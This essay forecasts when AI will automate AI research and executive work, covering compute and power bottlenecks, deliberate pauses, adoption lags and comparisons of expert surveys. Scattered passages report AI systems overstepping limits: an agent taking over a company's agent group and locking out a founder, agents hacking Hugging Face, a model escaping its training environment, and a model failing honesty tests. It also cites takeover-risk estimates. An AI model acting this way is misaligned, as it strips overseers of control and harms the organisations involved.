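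A reader can correct for some of this by writing down a probability for the milestone before and after reading the story, then asking what caused any change. The change may be justified if it came from a chart of computing power or an estimate of research taste, but it probably isn't if it came from plot details such as the stolen model or the worried president. It would also help to imagine a slow future in the same detail, in which models disappoint, data centres are cancelled, and managers try AI for a year and then go back to hiring people.

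## Allowing for bottlenecks, slow adoption and deliberate pauses

Most forecasts that put automated AI research in 2027 assume that nobody deliberately slows it down. Lifland and colleagues attach this condition to their forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Zvi thinks a SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028, but he also adds the condition "if we do nothing to slow down". People tend to repeat the date without the condition, and so treat a forecast of what is technically possible as a forecast of when it will happen.

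To convert one into the other properly, a forecaster has to decide where each possible delay belongs. Shortages of chips, data or time would hold back even a company that was going as fast as it could, so they belong inside the technical forecast. A deliberate pause comes on top of it. If F(t) is the probability that AI reaches the milestone by date t at full speed, and there is a chance p of a pause of length d, the probability for the actual calendar is

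(1 − p) × F(t) + p × F(t − d)

Slow adoption matters only if the milestone is about use, so the forecaster adds it last and keeps the two dates separate.

Some forecasters also adjust F by hand for delays they can't name. In August, Brendan Halstead's version of the AI Futures Model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and used 60% and 80% instead, according to the AI Futures Project.

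### The case for decades

People who expect automation to take decades disagree about why. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the main obstacle is outside the laboratory. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes three stages: inventing a method, building products with it, and diffusion, in which organisations rearrange their work around the products. They compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the whole building around many small motors, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, most slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, while people move into supervising it. On this view, AI will do much more of the routine work in 2028, but people will still direct it and be responsible for the results.

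Faster progress inside AI companies is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will take decades to spread, because a better model doesn't change a hospital's rules for buying software. Revenue is stronger evidence, since the leading companies' sales have been growing several-fold a year, which is fast for a technology that needs decades to spread. But customers mostly pay for assistance rather than full automation, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Their argument is weakest for AI research, where the company that builds the model is also its first user and can reorganize its own work in weeks.

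Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who used to work at Epoch AI, expect to wait until 2045 or later, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They still expect the economy eventually to double every year or two, and they founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. In their 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, they compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, in which more horsepower was only one part of the change. They think very smart AI will likewise be one of many changes, and they don't find an intelligence explosion plausible.

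Erdil also thinks that agency, roughly the ability to pursue a goal over a long time without someone else directing it, is much harder to build than the specialized skills AI already has. He and Matthew Barnett, another Epoch AI researcher, disagreed mainly about this, according to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. Barnett expected AI to transform economic growth in 10 to 15 years, and Erdil in 30 to 35 or more. The two say in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines* that Barnett's timeline is about a third as long as Erdil's, and that Dario Amodei's is shorter than Barnett's by a similar factor.

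Erdil's view implies that in 2028 AI will solve hard problems people give it but still need people to run the project. Anthropic's researchers already describe their work roughly this way. But AI has learned to solve hard problems sooner than Erdil expected. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue with Cotra and Kokotajlo, he described his median future, and a later commenter judged that progress had already been substantially faster. His doubt about an intelligence explosion has held up better, since nobody has yet observed a self-sustaining feedback loop.

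The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress driven by computing power to slow from 2027. Much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for its successes. Companies started with so little of it that they could increase it tenfold several times without adding much to the cost of a model. Once it uses half of the training budget, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by more than five. Ord also estimated in 2025 that a model needs about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to improve as much as it would from 100 times as much computing while answering. Nobody can check his forecast yet, but METR's report weakens it as an argument for a late date, because Anthropic sped up without its training compute growing any faster.

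Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought that agents couldn't learn on the job and would become reliable only slowly. He had concluded from his years on self-driving cars at Tesla that getting from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as getting from 99% to 99.9%. On this view, agents should be useful by 2028 but still need checking. He also said that coding agents had been little help with the unusual program he was writing. That was soon out of date, as he reported in January 2026 that agents were writing about 80% of his code. His point about reliability looks better, since the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks has grown far more slowly than the 50% horizon.

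Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that models trained mostly on text can't reach human-level intelligence because they don't acquire a working model of the physical world. In early 2025 he gave the current approach another three to five years, or until 2028 to 2030. The best systems at the end of 2026 are still language models, and they have done things that few people expected from predicting the next word. In November, Zvi reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is strong evidence that such models can find new ideas, but weak evidence about running a laboratory or a company, where no program can check the answer.

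### Chips, memory, power and data

A forecaster can estimate the cost of a chip shortage from the growth rates of effective compute. Suppose computing power grows only 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, while better algorithms go on tripling its efficiency. A milestone that was 13 months away is now about 18 months away. If algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast as they used to, which is within the range Cotra inferred for Anthropic, the wait is only about 15.5 months. But at the old rate for algorithms, the same shortage turns a wait of 20 years into one of 27. (The calculation leaves out that algorithms would also improve more slowly with fewer chips for experiments, so these delays are minimums.)

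Physical shortages therefore matter much more to someone who already expects a long wait. Supply over the next two years also depends mostly on factories and data centres that companies have already begun to build. Expanding supply beyond that will be hard, but it is unlikely to stop growing.

Memory is probably the tightest part of the chip supply. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had sold all its output for 2026, and a new memory factory usually takes at least two years to build.

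Power becomes more important later. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030 and found that power would be the first limit, followed by chips and then data. Even the power limit allowed about 2 × 10^29 operations, or 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. That estimate took little account of local politics. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that about 45 data-centre measures were on US ballots in November and about 33 restrictive ones passed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) puts the number at over 40. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Restrictions on new sites will have little effect on computing power in 2027 but could reduce it substantially by 2030.

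The effect of data is harder to quantify. The AI Futures Model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Eli Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would lengthen timelines a bit, at least for work where AI companies can't fully rely on synthetic data (examples that AI generates), which probably includes executive work.

### Experiments and laboratories

An AI lab can run more experiments by spending more money, but often can't make a single experiment finish sooner. METR tentatively expects that no bottleneck will stop progress at Anthropic within a year. However, long training runs and tests of how a finished model behaves still take weeks or months, which limits how soon one generation of models can follow another.

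The minimum time is much longer in other sciences. If an experiment takes six weeks, a laboratory can complete only 17 rounds in two years, however quickly AI analyzes the results. The laboratory could test more ideas per round by running a hundred experiments at once, but it would still have to wait six weeks before using what it learned. Clinical trials of a new drug commonly take more than five years.

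A forecast of twice as many new drugs has to allow for this waiting, but a forecast of when AI can do a biologist's planning and analysis does not.

These are rough judgments about when each limit matters most, with dates counted from December 2026.

| Limit | When it binds | Likely effect on the date of automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and other chip supply | Already | Months |
| Power | Some sites already; more widely from about 2028 | Little before 2028; years if research is still not automated by then |
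| Data | Soonest for skills whose results are hard to check | Small for coding; possibly years for executive skills |
| Time for training runs and tests | Already | Weeks or months per generation of models |
| Laboratory work | Already, in other sciences | None directly |

### From a capable system to a changed organisation

In January 2026 Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said people were beginning to realize how much real-world inertia would delay full societal change, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. This inertia would cause delay even if AI were already good enough to do the work.

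Suppose a drug company could rent an AI as good as its best research director in January 2028. Even a quick handover of the director's decisions would take two or three years. The company would have to give the AI access to decades of information, some of it on paper or in the memories of employees near retirement, and its security staff would want to know what the AI might do with that access. It would then be sensible to have the AI and the director make the same decisions side by side for a year or more, because bad choices of research project take that long to show. After that, the company's insurers and regulators would have to accept that no person made the decisions.

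Firms could take longer to trust AI agents if the agents misbehave. Zvi describes a case from November in which a GPT-6.2 Astra agent took over a company's internal group of agents, froze the lead agent and locked one of the founders out of his main way of controlling them. A firm that hears such stories will hesitate to let an AI allocate budgets, especially because its directors are legally responsible.

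The figures for adoption mostly measure assistance, and they go out of date quickly. In autumn 2025 about one in ten US firms told the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services, up from about one in 25 two years earlier. An earlier survey cited by Narayanan and Kapoor found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption can grow very fast from such a low base. According to Zvi, purchases by AI agents rose 80-fold in three months this autumn without visibly affecting the economy. If agents had previously made, say, one purchase in 100,000, they would now be making one in 1,250.

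Some firms adopt AI faster. Zvi also reports that Colgate replaced its market research with questions to simulated consumers, for which it claims 90% accuracy. Mistakes in a toothpaste survey do little harm, so Colgate didn't need a long trial. New companies can also build themselves around AI from the start, and established companies may have to adopt it sooner if they begin losing customers to these newcomers. A lag of one to five years between a capable AI and its wide use in research and management seems reasonable, with the shortest lags in software and the longest in medicine and government. AI research is the exception, because AI companies start using their own new models almost at once.

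### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its development over safety for the first time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This pause and later steps by the two leading companies were mostly brief.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
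| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer |
| OpenAI | Training of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 came out in November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days for each model |

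OpenAI's September pause began after a model found a way out of its offline training environment, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI has since resumed training without internet access and intends to keep access blocked until it has adequate safeguards. Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident, and staff used the time to fix over 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

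OpenAI's two training stops with known lengths add up to 25 days. That total overstates the lost time, because the August stop was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products", according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*. The new monitoring, part of OpenAI's stricter security, also adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If all of a company's computing needed that much extra power, 3.6-fold annual growth in computing power would make up for it in about seven weeks. Brief interruptions have also become routine, because OpenAI expects staff to pause any activity that triggers the monitoring's most serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

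A cancelled release delays public access much more than it delays research. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty. OpenAI released a successor on 17 November, nearly two months after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A forecaster who watches only public models would see a two-month gap, even if research inside the company had hardly slowed.

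Some of this slowing isn't really optional. OpenAI held the model back partly because it didn't reliably stay within what users had authorized, a flaw that also makes an agent less useful as a researcher. Halstead had suggested in August that poor alignment might become the main thing holding back an Automated Coder. This kind of delay belongs in the technical forecast, and counting it again as a deliberate pause would make the predicted date too late.

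### When a slowdown costs years

Dario Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). None of them has proposed stopping for years. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", as he wrote in a November essay quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

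In that essay he proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to develop its successors, instead of the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. Suppose AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, and the extra 0.7 doubles every 3.3 months. If researchers always have to use models that are 14 days older, the factor falls to about 1.64. If the models are 60 to 90 days older, it falls to between 1.46 and 1.38, so work that would take a year without a wait would take 14 or 15 months. That slows progress substantially, but it doesn't move a near-term median forecast by years.

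A pause by a single company can't delay the milestone by years, because the milestone arrives when the first company reaches it. In the AI Futures Project's first grading of AI 2027, the leading American companies were within about two months of each other. If the leader stopped for three years and its closest rival carried on, the date would move by about two months. A delay of years would require all of the leading companies to stop, and probably their Chinese competitors too.

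A pause in training could delay full automation by less time than the pause itself lasts. If companies kept buying chips during a two-year pause, they would end it with about 13 times as much computing power as they had at the start. At the earlier rates of growth, that increase would provide almost 13 months of progress, so the pause would delay automation by only about 11 months. If investors stopped paying for chips, or researchers left the field, the delay could be the full two years or more.

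No law now in force limits how fast an American company may develop AI, though the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers of the most capable models to manage or report certain risks. The accord that company leaders signed with Donald Trump in September is voluntary, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) describes a White House directive that tells AI firms to secure their systems.

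Two proposals in Congress could cause a longer delay. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists. GPT-4 probably passed that threshold in 2023, so the bill would cover nearly every frontier model. The bill is still in committee, Landes notes.

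Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and could veto a bill. Overriding him takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists 56 Democratic senators and at least 259 Democratic representatives, so an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects winning those votes to be pretty hard at today's level of concern. He thinks narrower measures, such as export controls, have better prospects. But he also cites polling in which four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development, and another serious incident could change votes quickly.

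### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster in early December 2026 thinks that, if nobody slows it down, AI has a 10% chance of automating AI research by early April 2027, a 50% chance by the end of 2027 and a 90% chance by May 2030. (This is a lognormal distribution with a median of 13 months and a standard deviation of 0.9 in the logarithm.) She also sees a 30% chance of a pause that starts before the milestone and delays it by two years. She expects other organisations to need between one and five years to use such a system widely, with every length in that range equally likely.

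If the pause happens, AI can't reach the milestone before December 2028. Until then, the probability that AI has reached it is 0.7 × F(t), where 0.7 is the chance of no pause and F(t) is the probability in her technical forecast that AI reaches it by date t. Her new median is the date when this product reaches 50%, which requires F(t) to be about 71%. Her technical forecast reaches 71% in September 2028, nearly nine months after her original median.

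| Forecast | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, if nobody slows down | Early April 2027 | End of 2027 | May 2030 |
| Capability, with the chance of a pause | End of April 2027 | September 2028 | April 2031 |
| Wide deployment, with the chance of a pause | July 2029 | November 2031 | October 2034 |

Multiplying a two-year delay by its 30% chance gives about seven months, which is the change in the average date but not in the median. The median moves faster as the pause becomes more likely, and would reach July 2029 at a 60% chance. If companies kept buying chips and the pause delayed automation by only 11 months, a 30% chance would move the median to May 2028.

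The adoption lag affects the date of wide deployment far more than the pause does. With no chance of a pause, the median for wide deployment would still be April 2031. Someone could therefore misjudge the chance of a pause and still make a decent forecast of when most laboratories will have replaced their researchers.

A 30% chance of a two-year pause starting before the end of 2027 seems high, given the veto and the need to include China. The chance should also depend on how fast AI progresses. Governments are more likely to intervene if AI is visibly about to automate research, and may have nothing to pause if progress is slow. A pause would therefore mostly delay automation in scenarios where it would otherwise come early.

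The example is about AI research. For executive work, the forecaster would first add the lag in the ability itself, which may be zero to six years, and then the time for adoption.

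## Comparing published forecasts and expert surveys

Published forecasts of when AI will automate research and management run from early 2027 into the next century. The range would be much narrower if everyone had answered the same question on the same day.

### Forecasts made after METR's report

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their individual estimates of the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave a SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

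The two forecasts together imply a very short gap between automating AI research and automating the rest of experts' mental work. Suppose an author gives a SAR in 2027 a 75% chance and a TED-AI before 2028 a 50% chance. These forecasts imply that in two-thirds of the cases where the SAR arrives in 2027, AI also masters executive work by the end of that year. Someone who expects executive ability to lag by about two years could accept the whole argument for a SAR in 2027 and still give a TED-AI before 2028 a far lower probability.

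Zvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. But he also thinks most of those who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, because the companies had already been saying much the same thing.

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In a Toronto lecture published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to 12 months. He said he has no quantitative model for this and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion.

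A takeover forecast isn't directly comparable with the others, because a takeover requires AI that is powerful enough to win and also tries to take over. Christiano gave a more comparable figure, putting the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow, according to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

His second lecture covered the reasons. In September he had thought there was a 50% chance of sustained acceleration, and by November he said about two-thirds, on data in which he had low confidence, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take about ten hours, on which AI had gone from under 2% acceptable work to around 40% in a year. (This sounds like the Remote Labor Index, where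 the best score in July was 16.1%.)

He also argued that, because of AI, mathematics had advanced more in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning progressed the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he acknowledged machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. This is a large concession because proofs are unusually easy to check.

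Cotra wrote on 6 November that the naive extrapolation from METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. This describes what happens if the trend continues unchanged, so quoting it as her median forecast would be a mistake.

### Forecasts from earlier in 2026

Several well-known forecasts predate METR's report, and the forecasters would probably predict faster automation if they updated them today. In the spring, for example, Ryan Greenblatt put the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%. METR later found a much larger acceleration than he had expected.

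In May, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. These estimates are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's official forecast. According to Redwood Research, Clark had confirmed in September 2025 that the company still expected something like "powerful AI" by early 2027. Powerful AI would have to automate AI research and much more, so Clark's estimate implies a chance below 30% that it arrives by early 2027. Either Clark had become more cautious or "we expect" never meant a probability above 50%.

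OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but goals are hard to turn into probabilities. A company might choose a date it has a 30% chance of meeting, because an ambitious deadline helps staff focus, or one it has an 80% chance of meeting, because missing it would be embarrassing.

According to Reed (2026), Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the new research organisation Resolution, said in June that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, or by mid-2028 to mid-2029. "Could" means only that he considers this possible, without specifying how likely he thinks it is.

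### How AI Impacts surveyed researchers

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran the best-known academic survey in October 2023. It contacted researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and about 15% of them (2,778) replied. Researchers with strong views about the future of AI may have been more willing to reply.

The survey covered two closely related milestones:

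- High-level machine intelligence exists when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labour exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

For both, AI Impacts told respondents to think about what is feasible and ignore adoption. It also told them to disregard work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

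The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, although the two milestones ought to arrive almost together. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job.

Each respondent answered only one of the two questions, so hardly anyone could have noticed the conflict. Before the question about labour, respondents also estimated dates for particular jobs and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated, which would have reminded them of the hard cases. The wording probably contributes too, since "task" suggests something short with a clear end, while "occupation" suggests years of dealing with colleagues and answering for mistakes. If so, the later date is closer to what these researchers thought about executive work.

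The wording of the question and the method of combining answers also affect the result. Some respondents estimated how likely the milestone was within a given number of years, and others estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability. The first question generally produces later dates. AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a long late tail, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves.

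Suppose one researcher gives a milestone a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives it 10%. The average is 50%, so the combined median is 2040, even though neither researcher's own median is 2040. The 2116 figure has a further weakness. The questions with fixed years looked no more than 50 years ahead, so for many respondents the later probabilities had to be extrapolated from a fitted curve.

Most people in the field had not yet seen a useful coding agent when they answered the 2023 survey. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. If opinions can move that far in a year, the 2023 answers are better evidence of how question wording affects forecasts than of what AI researchers think now.

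### The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. Its June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives a median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

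Both medians apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, and someone who thinks AGI may not come this century has no date to offer for those cases. The condition makes the headline earlier than an ordinary median would be. An 80% chance of arrival by 2100, with even odds of arrival by 2050 if it does, means a 40% chance by 2050. A lognormal curve through both points reaches 50% around 2057. (That treats the panel as one person, since the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.)

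The definition is also demanding. The AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. An AI that outperformed nearly all lawyers, engineers and chief executives but was a mediocre diplomat would not meet it. The forecast date is also when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after the AI meets the definition, because experts may disagree about whether it has.

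Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and earn points for accuracy, gave much earlier dates in late July 2026. The median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900).

Neither milestone requires AI to do research or executive work. To meet the weaker one, it must pass a conversation test, a language puzzle and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. The stronger one adds harder exams, programming problems and having a robot assemble a complicated model car. AI could do most AI research before a robot can assemble the car, or it could pass every test and still be unable to manage a project. So the 18 years between Metaculus' 2032 and the experts' 2050 may be due more to the choice of tests than to who made the forecasts.

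### The estimates side by side

A dash means that the headline figure comes without a stated condition.

| Who | When | Milestone | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Zvi | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | – |
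| Christiano, in his interview | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | Development doesn't slow |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year, as an extrapolation | Acceleration compounds |
| Irving | June 2026 | Superintelligence | "Could" arrive in two to three years | – |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its successor alone | About 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 | – |
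| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | AI research fully automated | A little under 30% by end of 2028 | – |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A goal, not a forecast |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2050 | Arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2047 | Arrives before 2100 |
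| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 | – |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Science continues undisrupted |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | Science continues undisrupted |

Most of these headline forecasts give a single point on a distribution, so readers can't tell how sure the forecaster is. Clark gives two numbers, which together imply about a 30% chance that automation happens in 2028 and a 70% chance that it hasn't happened by the end of 2027. If it hasn't happened by then, his forecast puts the chance of it happening in the following year at about 43% (0.3 ÷ 0.7).

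### Converting the forecasts to one milestone

Five of the forecasts can be compared on roughly the same question: how likely is AI to have automated AI research by the end of 2028 if nobody slows it down? Where a forecaster gave only an earlier date, the table extends the forecast using a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 0.9, the same as in the worked example on pauses.

| Who | Chance by the end of 2028 | What the conversion assumes |
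|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | At least 75% | Median no later than the end of 2027 |
| Zvi | About 70% | "Not so far under" 50% means 40% to 45% |
| Christiano | At least 65% | Any superintelligence can do AI research |
| Clark | About 60% | No slowdown |
| Greenblatt | A little under 30% | No slowdown |

Four of the five estimates are now within about 15 points of one another, which is less than the error in the conversion. Greenblatt's is the exception, and it is one of the two that predate METR's report. Lifland's median for a SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027 in the meantime, so an update from Greenblatt could bring his estimate much closer to the others.

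The disagreement is much larger for AI that can do all expert mental work. A 35% to 65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028 puts the median around the end of 2027. The experts' median, without the condition about 2100, is around 2057. The two definitions are fairly close because each is stricter in one way. A TED-AI must match more skilled people, while the panel's AGI must succeed in every occupation.

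Some of the 30-year gap comes from the survey's date and conditions. If the experts' forecasts have shifted as much as Lifland's since the spring, their median is now three years earlier. Assuming no deliberate slowdown might remove another year or two. If the occupations that are hardest to automate and the wait for general agreement account for ten years, which seems generous, about 15 years remain. These are guesses, but no plausible set of corrections makes the two groups agree.

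The remaining differences mostly reflect disagreement about what will happen. The AI Futures Project expects automated AI research to produce broadly capable AI within months, while most of the experts presumably expect the intelligence explosion to stall or other professions to remain unautomated for a long time.

### What each group knows and wants

The forecasters who agree are not independent. All of those who wrote in November were reacting to the same report, which had its most important evidence removed, and they help with one another's work. Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Redwood Research thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland in its post questioning Anthropic's forecast. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Cotra and Christiano are married. METR began as a project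 of the research centre that Christiano founded. Their agreement should count as more than one independent opinion but far fewer than five.

People also choose to work on AI safety because they already expect powerful AI fairly soon, so a poll of them would give early dates in almost any year. Urgency helps some of their organisations raise money, though Gizmodo called it cynical to stop at that explanation, according to Infobae. AI safety workers also know the evidence unusually well. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and thinks the debate about self-improving AI has become too extreme, still grants in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) that people with this worldview have been right about an awful lot so far. Christiano says his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress than occurred.

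Staff at AI companies see results that outsiders don't, but they don't all draw the same conclusion from them. Ball reports that David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking in a personal capacity, doubted the METR result. Between them, they objected that the public report lacks rigour, partly because of the redactions, and that Anthropic's spending on chips has grown even faster than its capabilities. If METR is right that training compute wasn't the cause, the second objection holds only if the extra chips helped in some other way, such as by running more experiments. Both men work for competitors of Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about their doubts too.

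Anthropic's most carefully worded statement is in its share sale documents, where it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, which makes the statement more credible than one in an interview. But they can also sue over risks a company left out, so lawyers tend to include anything that might happen, and a claim that something "may" happen is hard to prove false.

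METR has seen more private data than any other outside group, and Anthropic decides how much it sees. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. Because METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill, it has some reason to avoid offending the company, although it did publish a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic's own.

Academic researchers have less to gain from any particular date. But being good at machine learning doesn't make someone good at forecasting it, and answering a long questionnaire once doesn't require following the evidence every week. Superforecasters have earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two, where they get feedback, and nobody has a track record on events decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially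 underestimating progress. On Metaculus, some forecasters revise their numbers after every model release, while others haven't changed theirs in years. The site reduces this problem by giving recent forecasts more weight, but it also awards points for good forecasts on everything from elections to epidemics, so working on a careful AGI forecast is rarely the best way for forecasters to earn points with their time.

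Recent evidence from inside AI companies deserves much more weight than any of the surveys in forecasting when AI research will be automated. It has less of an advantage for executive work. Anthropic's private data can show how quickly its researchers improve a model, but it contains very little about whether AI could run a hospital or a shipping company. An economist who has studied such organisations may know more about that than anyone at METR.

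## Setting the confidence interval

Published forecasts of similar milestones differ by decades, so a forecaster needs to give an 80% interval as well as a median, to show how far off her median might be. If her dates are consistently too early or too late, she is biased and should shift the whole interval. An overconfident forecaster should widen her intervals, because answers fall outside them too often on both sides.

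### Calibration when the event happens once

A calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain the answer about four times in five. A single event isn't enough to check whether a forecaster is calibrated. If AI automates research in 2029, an interval from 2027 to 2031 would contain that date, but so would one from 2027 to 2080. A miss would be only weak evidence of poor calibration, because a calibrated forecaster also misses about one time in five.

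That leaves intermediate questions, such as when AI will succeed more than half the time at tasks that take an AI company's own engineers a full working day. In late 2025, Redwood Research expected this to happen by early 2027. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded 35% of the time on tasks of four to eight hours, so the prediction could still be wrong.

It takes many such questions to show that a forecaster is overconfident. Suppose only 60% of her "80% intervals" contain the answer. On ten questions she would get about six right, and a calibrated forecaster would do that badly about one time in eight. On 38 questions she would get about 23 right, and a calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than one time in a hundred. But this assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about AI mostly aren't. In a year of fast progress, nearly every benchmark result exceeds expectations,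 so ten misses may be no more evidence of overconfidence than one.

### How the medians moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have documented the changes in their AGI forecasts in unusual detail. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the median dates they forecast at different times up to January 2026. They now use "AGI" to mean a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

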